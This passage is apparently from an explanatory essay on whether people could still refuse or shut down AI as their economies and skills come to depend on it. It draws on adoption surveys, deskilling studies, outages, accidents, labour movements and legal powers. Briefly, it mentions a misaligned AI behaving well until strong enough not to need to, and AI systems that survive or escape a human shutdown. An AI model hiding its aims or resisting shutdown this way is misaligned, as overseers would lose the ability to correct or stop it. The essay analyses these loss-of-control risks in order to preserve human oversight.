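| 6 | 20% | 70% |
| 8 | 0% | 90% |

The share of the AI's inputs that people can withhold and the share of their income that they risk by refusing are equal after 3.5 years, because 80 − 10 × 3.5 and 10 + 10 × 3.5 both equal 45. If people refuse in year 1, they withhold 70 per cent of the inputs and risk 20 per cent of their income. If they wait until year 4, they withhold 40 per cent and risk 50 per cent, so by this measure they have acted late.

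The crossing point is the deadline for refusing only under particular assumptions. Suppose the chance of a refusal stopping the AI equals the share of inputs that only people can supply, and refusing costs people one year of the income that depends on the AI. Let M be the damage the AI would otherwise do, measured in years of total human income. Refusing is then worthwhile as long as M times the share of inputs that only people can supply is greater than the share of income that depends on the AI, which is true until year (8M − 1) ÷ (M + 1).

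| Damage the AI would do (M) | Refusing is worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| Half a year's income | Year 2 |
| One year's income | Year 3.5 |
| Five years' income | Year 6.5 |

So year 3.5 is the deadline only if the expected damage equals one year's income. People facing extinction should be willing to refuse much later, though not after year 8, when they have nothing left to withhold. The table also shows that if an AI would cost people five years' income but they believe it would cost half a year's, they will stop thinking refusal is worthwhile 4.5 years too soon.

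The percentage of inputs that people still supply can be very misleading, because an AI may need all of its inputs. If the last 10 per cent included repairs to the power supply, people could still stop the AI in year 7, but they would abruptly lose that ability when robots learned to do the repairs. The inputs an AI needs to run without people therefore matter more than the overall percentage. However, an AI that could run a smaller version of itself on fewer inputs might survive a refusal even in year 1.

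The income figures are also an incomplete measure of how much people depend on the AI. All of a shop's sales may pass through an AI that orders its stock, yet the shop may lose only a little if it goes back to ordering by hand. A patient on an AI-controlled ward could lose far more than income. An average of 30 per cent may also include some people who don't depend on the AI at all and others who depend on it completely and will fight to keep it.

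People also need time to organise. If it takes 18 months to write rules, win over suppliers and arrange substitutes, people have to decide by year 2 on a refusal that must start by year 3.5. In year 2 they still supply most of what the AI needs and get less than a third of their income through the AI, so they might reasonably think they have plenty of time.

Integration may not proceed at a steady rate. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and AI. Under some conditions, firms reduce their share of human workers smoothly as AI improves. Under others, each firm uses either people or machines, and the firms staffed by people can all go out of business once production by machines becomes cheaper. Steady progress in AI could therefore change the economy gradually or suddenly. Jedlička adds that countries will adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions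 differ, so a country that adopted it slowly might still be able to refuse after others no longer could.

### How much firms depend on AI now

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. The share using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance it rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent.

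Large firms use AI more than smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that an average of 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees had used it by October 2026. Use also varies widely by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share in spring 2026 at 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14 per cent in retail.

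Part of the apparent jump from early 2025 to these figures comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function. Firms have been good at predicting their own use. Under the old question, around 9 per cent said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026).

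Most of this use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI last winter used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2 per cent had cut jobs because of it. But firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs, as the theory of gradual integration would predict.

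Other surveys find many more AI users, but their use is equally limited. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of the executives' firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. They expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended the bank's course for small businesses. Although 86 per cent used AI, only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations.

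Business owners are already reluctant to give up AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78 per cent of small businesses that used AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would reduce their profits. The Chamber is a business lobby whose members have an interest in opposing limits. Slower growth is also a much smaller loss than closure.

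On this evidence, most economies are probably near the beginning of the timing illustration, when people could still refuse fairly easily. But knowing that a firm uses AI isn't enough to tell how long it could manage without it. A bank that uses AI for one task may depend on it heavily if that task is detecting fraud, while a marketing agency that uses it all day could go back to writing its own advertisements.

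### Lost skills and sudden outages

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from endoscopists, doctors who look inside the bowel for growths that can become cancer. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a 21 per cent fall in how often they found such growths without AI after twelve weeks of working with it. In the original study, from four Polish clinics, doctors found growths in 22.4 per cent of these examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something other than AI use may have contributed to the fall.

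Even at the lower rate, these doctors could still examine patients if a hospital disconnected the AI. Patients would be somewhat worse off, and a few might die of cancers that a doctor had missed. This is usually the situation after a few months of dependence. It would be far worse after a generation in which nobody had learned to do the examination unaided.

*The enrichment paradox* describes a mathematical model in which people's skills stay fairly stable until AI reaches a critical level of ability, then collapse. The skills don't recover easily, because people need some skill to practise and improve. The model also predicts that people would keep most of their ability if they had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and that occasional AI failures would help by forcing them to practise. These predictions still need testing, but an airline that makes its pilots fly by hand from time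 to time relies on the same idea.

Outages give a rough idea of the damage a sudden refusal might do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The software had become part of so many systems that its failure stopped them, even though it wasn't an AI that made decisions and most people had never heard of it. A planned withdrawal would do less damage because people could prepare for it, but if a society refused an AI for good, the loss would be permanent, unlike the CrowdStrike outage.

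### Accidents as warnings

An accident could alarm many people at once, which gradual integration does not do. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that campaigners should be ready to use an accident to win a ban on dangerous AI research. They suggest that preventing small accidents might increase the danger, because the public would see no reason for a ban.

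In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo doubt that letting an AI accident happen would lead to a ban. They object that it is hard to justify allowing serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also think the accident would have to be the right size. The companies that profit from AI could call a small accident a fault that they had fixed, while after a very large one it might be too late to regain control. A misaligned AI might also behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, in which case there would be no warning.

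Accidents have sometimes stopped people from using a technology they depended on. Japan got almost 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. The authorities kept each surviving reactor shut after it stopped for routine inspection, and by May 2012 none was running. The country used less electricity and burned more imported gas and oil. Two reactors ran again for about a year, but the lasting return to nuclear power began only in August 2015.

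Japan's example suggests that an accident can lead people to stop using something they depend on quite heavily, if they have kept an alternative. Japan still had its old gas and oil power stations, and staff who knew how to run them. The same public anger would achieve much less at a hospital that had closed its training courses and thrown out its paper records. The Japanese government also knew where every reactor was and could turn each one off, which may not be true of an autonomous AI.

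People may respond to an accident by relying on AI even more. If an AI prescribes a fatal dose, the cheapest remedy may be a second AI that checks the first. The hospital is then less likely to repeat that mistake, but harder to run without AI. Accidents are therefore most likely to encourage refusal in the early years, and their effect depends on whether somebody has already prepared a realistic way to do without the system.

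### A labour movement against AI

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger over lost jobs. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed while they look for work or retrain, and some may not bother to retrain for jobs they expect AI to take next. Companies can't dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault. Unions already have members and international links, and small businesses that fear for their survival might join them. Together they could press governments to ban research on the most advanced AI, which would also protect people who had never worried about extinction.

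The proposal depends on job losses coming quickly. Sterri and Skjelbred say that slow displacement could prevent a movement from forming, because some workers find jobs in new industries, governments make small concessions, and those who remain unemployed may blame themselves for not learning the right skills. These effects make gradual integration hard to resist, so their reply works best against rapid displacement.

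They conclude that campaigners might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften its effects, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They admit that this could also bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. It could also destroy the campaigners' credibility, since workers are unlikely to follow people who helped put them out of work. The authors suggest dividing the two tasks between different groups, but they aren't sure this could stay secret.

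A labour movement also has to act while its members still have jobs. In another invented example, suppose the share of remaining workers willing to strike equals the share of jobs that AI has already taken. When AI has taken 10 per cent of jobs, a tenth of the remaining workers will strike, which is 9 per cent of the original workforce. The strike is largest when AI has taken half the jobs, at 25 per cent of the original workforce. When AI has taken 90 per cent, nine in ten of the remaining workers will strike, but they are again only 9 per cent of the original workforce.

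Workers can act before they lose their jobs, as American dockworkers did over automated cranes. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also cites the Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines never returned on the old scale. But many farmers had gained little from them and could easily go back to threshing by hand. A company that had reorganised everything around AI would resist giving it up much more strongly.

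Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to cause a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that advanced models are so expensive that investors will want to see profits first, and that these will come from automating work. That seems plausible, but investors have financed OpenAI through years of heavy losses in the hope of future profits. An AI company could also earn a great deal from helping people do their jobs, which most firms that use AI say it does now. The labour proposal gives unions a good reason to act early. It would be risky to count on mass unemployment arriving before dangerous AI.

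### Owners and voters

People can keep their legal rights even if machines take over their work. Shareholders would still own the companies that run AI systems, and legislatures could still tax or ban them. A legal order also needs far fewer participants than a boycott. For example, export restrictions from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. These legal powers are probably the best reply to the argument from gradual integration, because they don't depend on anyone's labour being valuable.

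But owners may have the least reason to use their rights. A pension fund that owns shares in an AI company can vote to shut down the company's systems, but doing so would make the fund's members poorer. Voters are in a similar position once enough of their income depends on AI. Jedlička imagines that AI companies, their employees and everyone else who makes a living from AI would form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend it politically. In year 4 of the timing illustration, half of all income depends on the AI, so such a bloc might win an election.

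People can also keep their rights but lose the ability to use them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a democracy in which politicians still make the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a parliament that votes to switch off an AI but can't get it done has lost control in that matter, even if no AI has gained it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues think people can lose control in this way to AI systems far below superintelligence.

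*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but points out that the loss becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of recovering that influence. Dependence doesn't always remove those means. People depend completely on water companies but can still regulate them, because they know what the companies should be doing, can replace the managers and have independent inspectors.

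Legal power over AI will probably last longest where governments keep human officials who can enforce the law without the AI's help. A government can't enforce a shutdown if it relies on the same AI to find the data centres, draft the order and check compliance. If human officials can still do these things, however slowly, a vote to stop the AI can have an effect even after machines do most other work.
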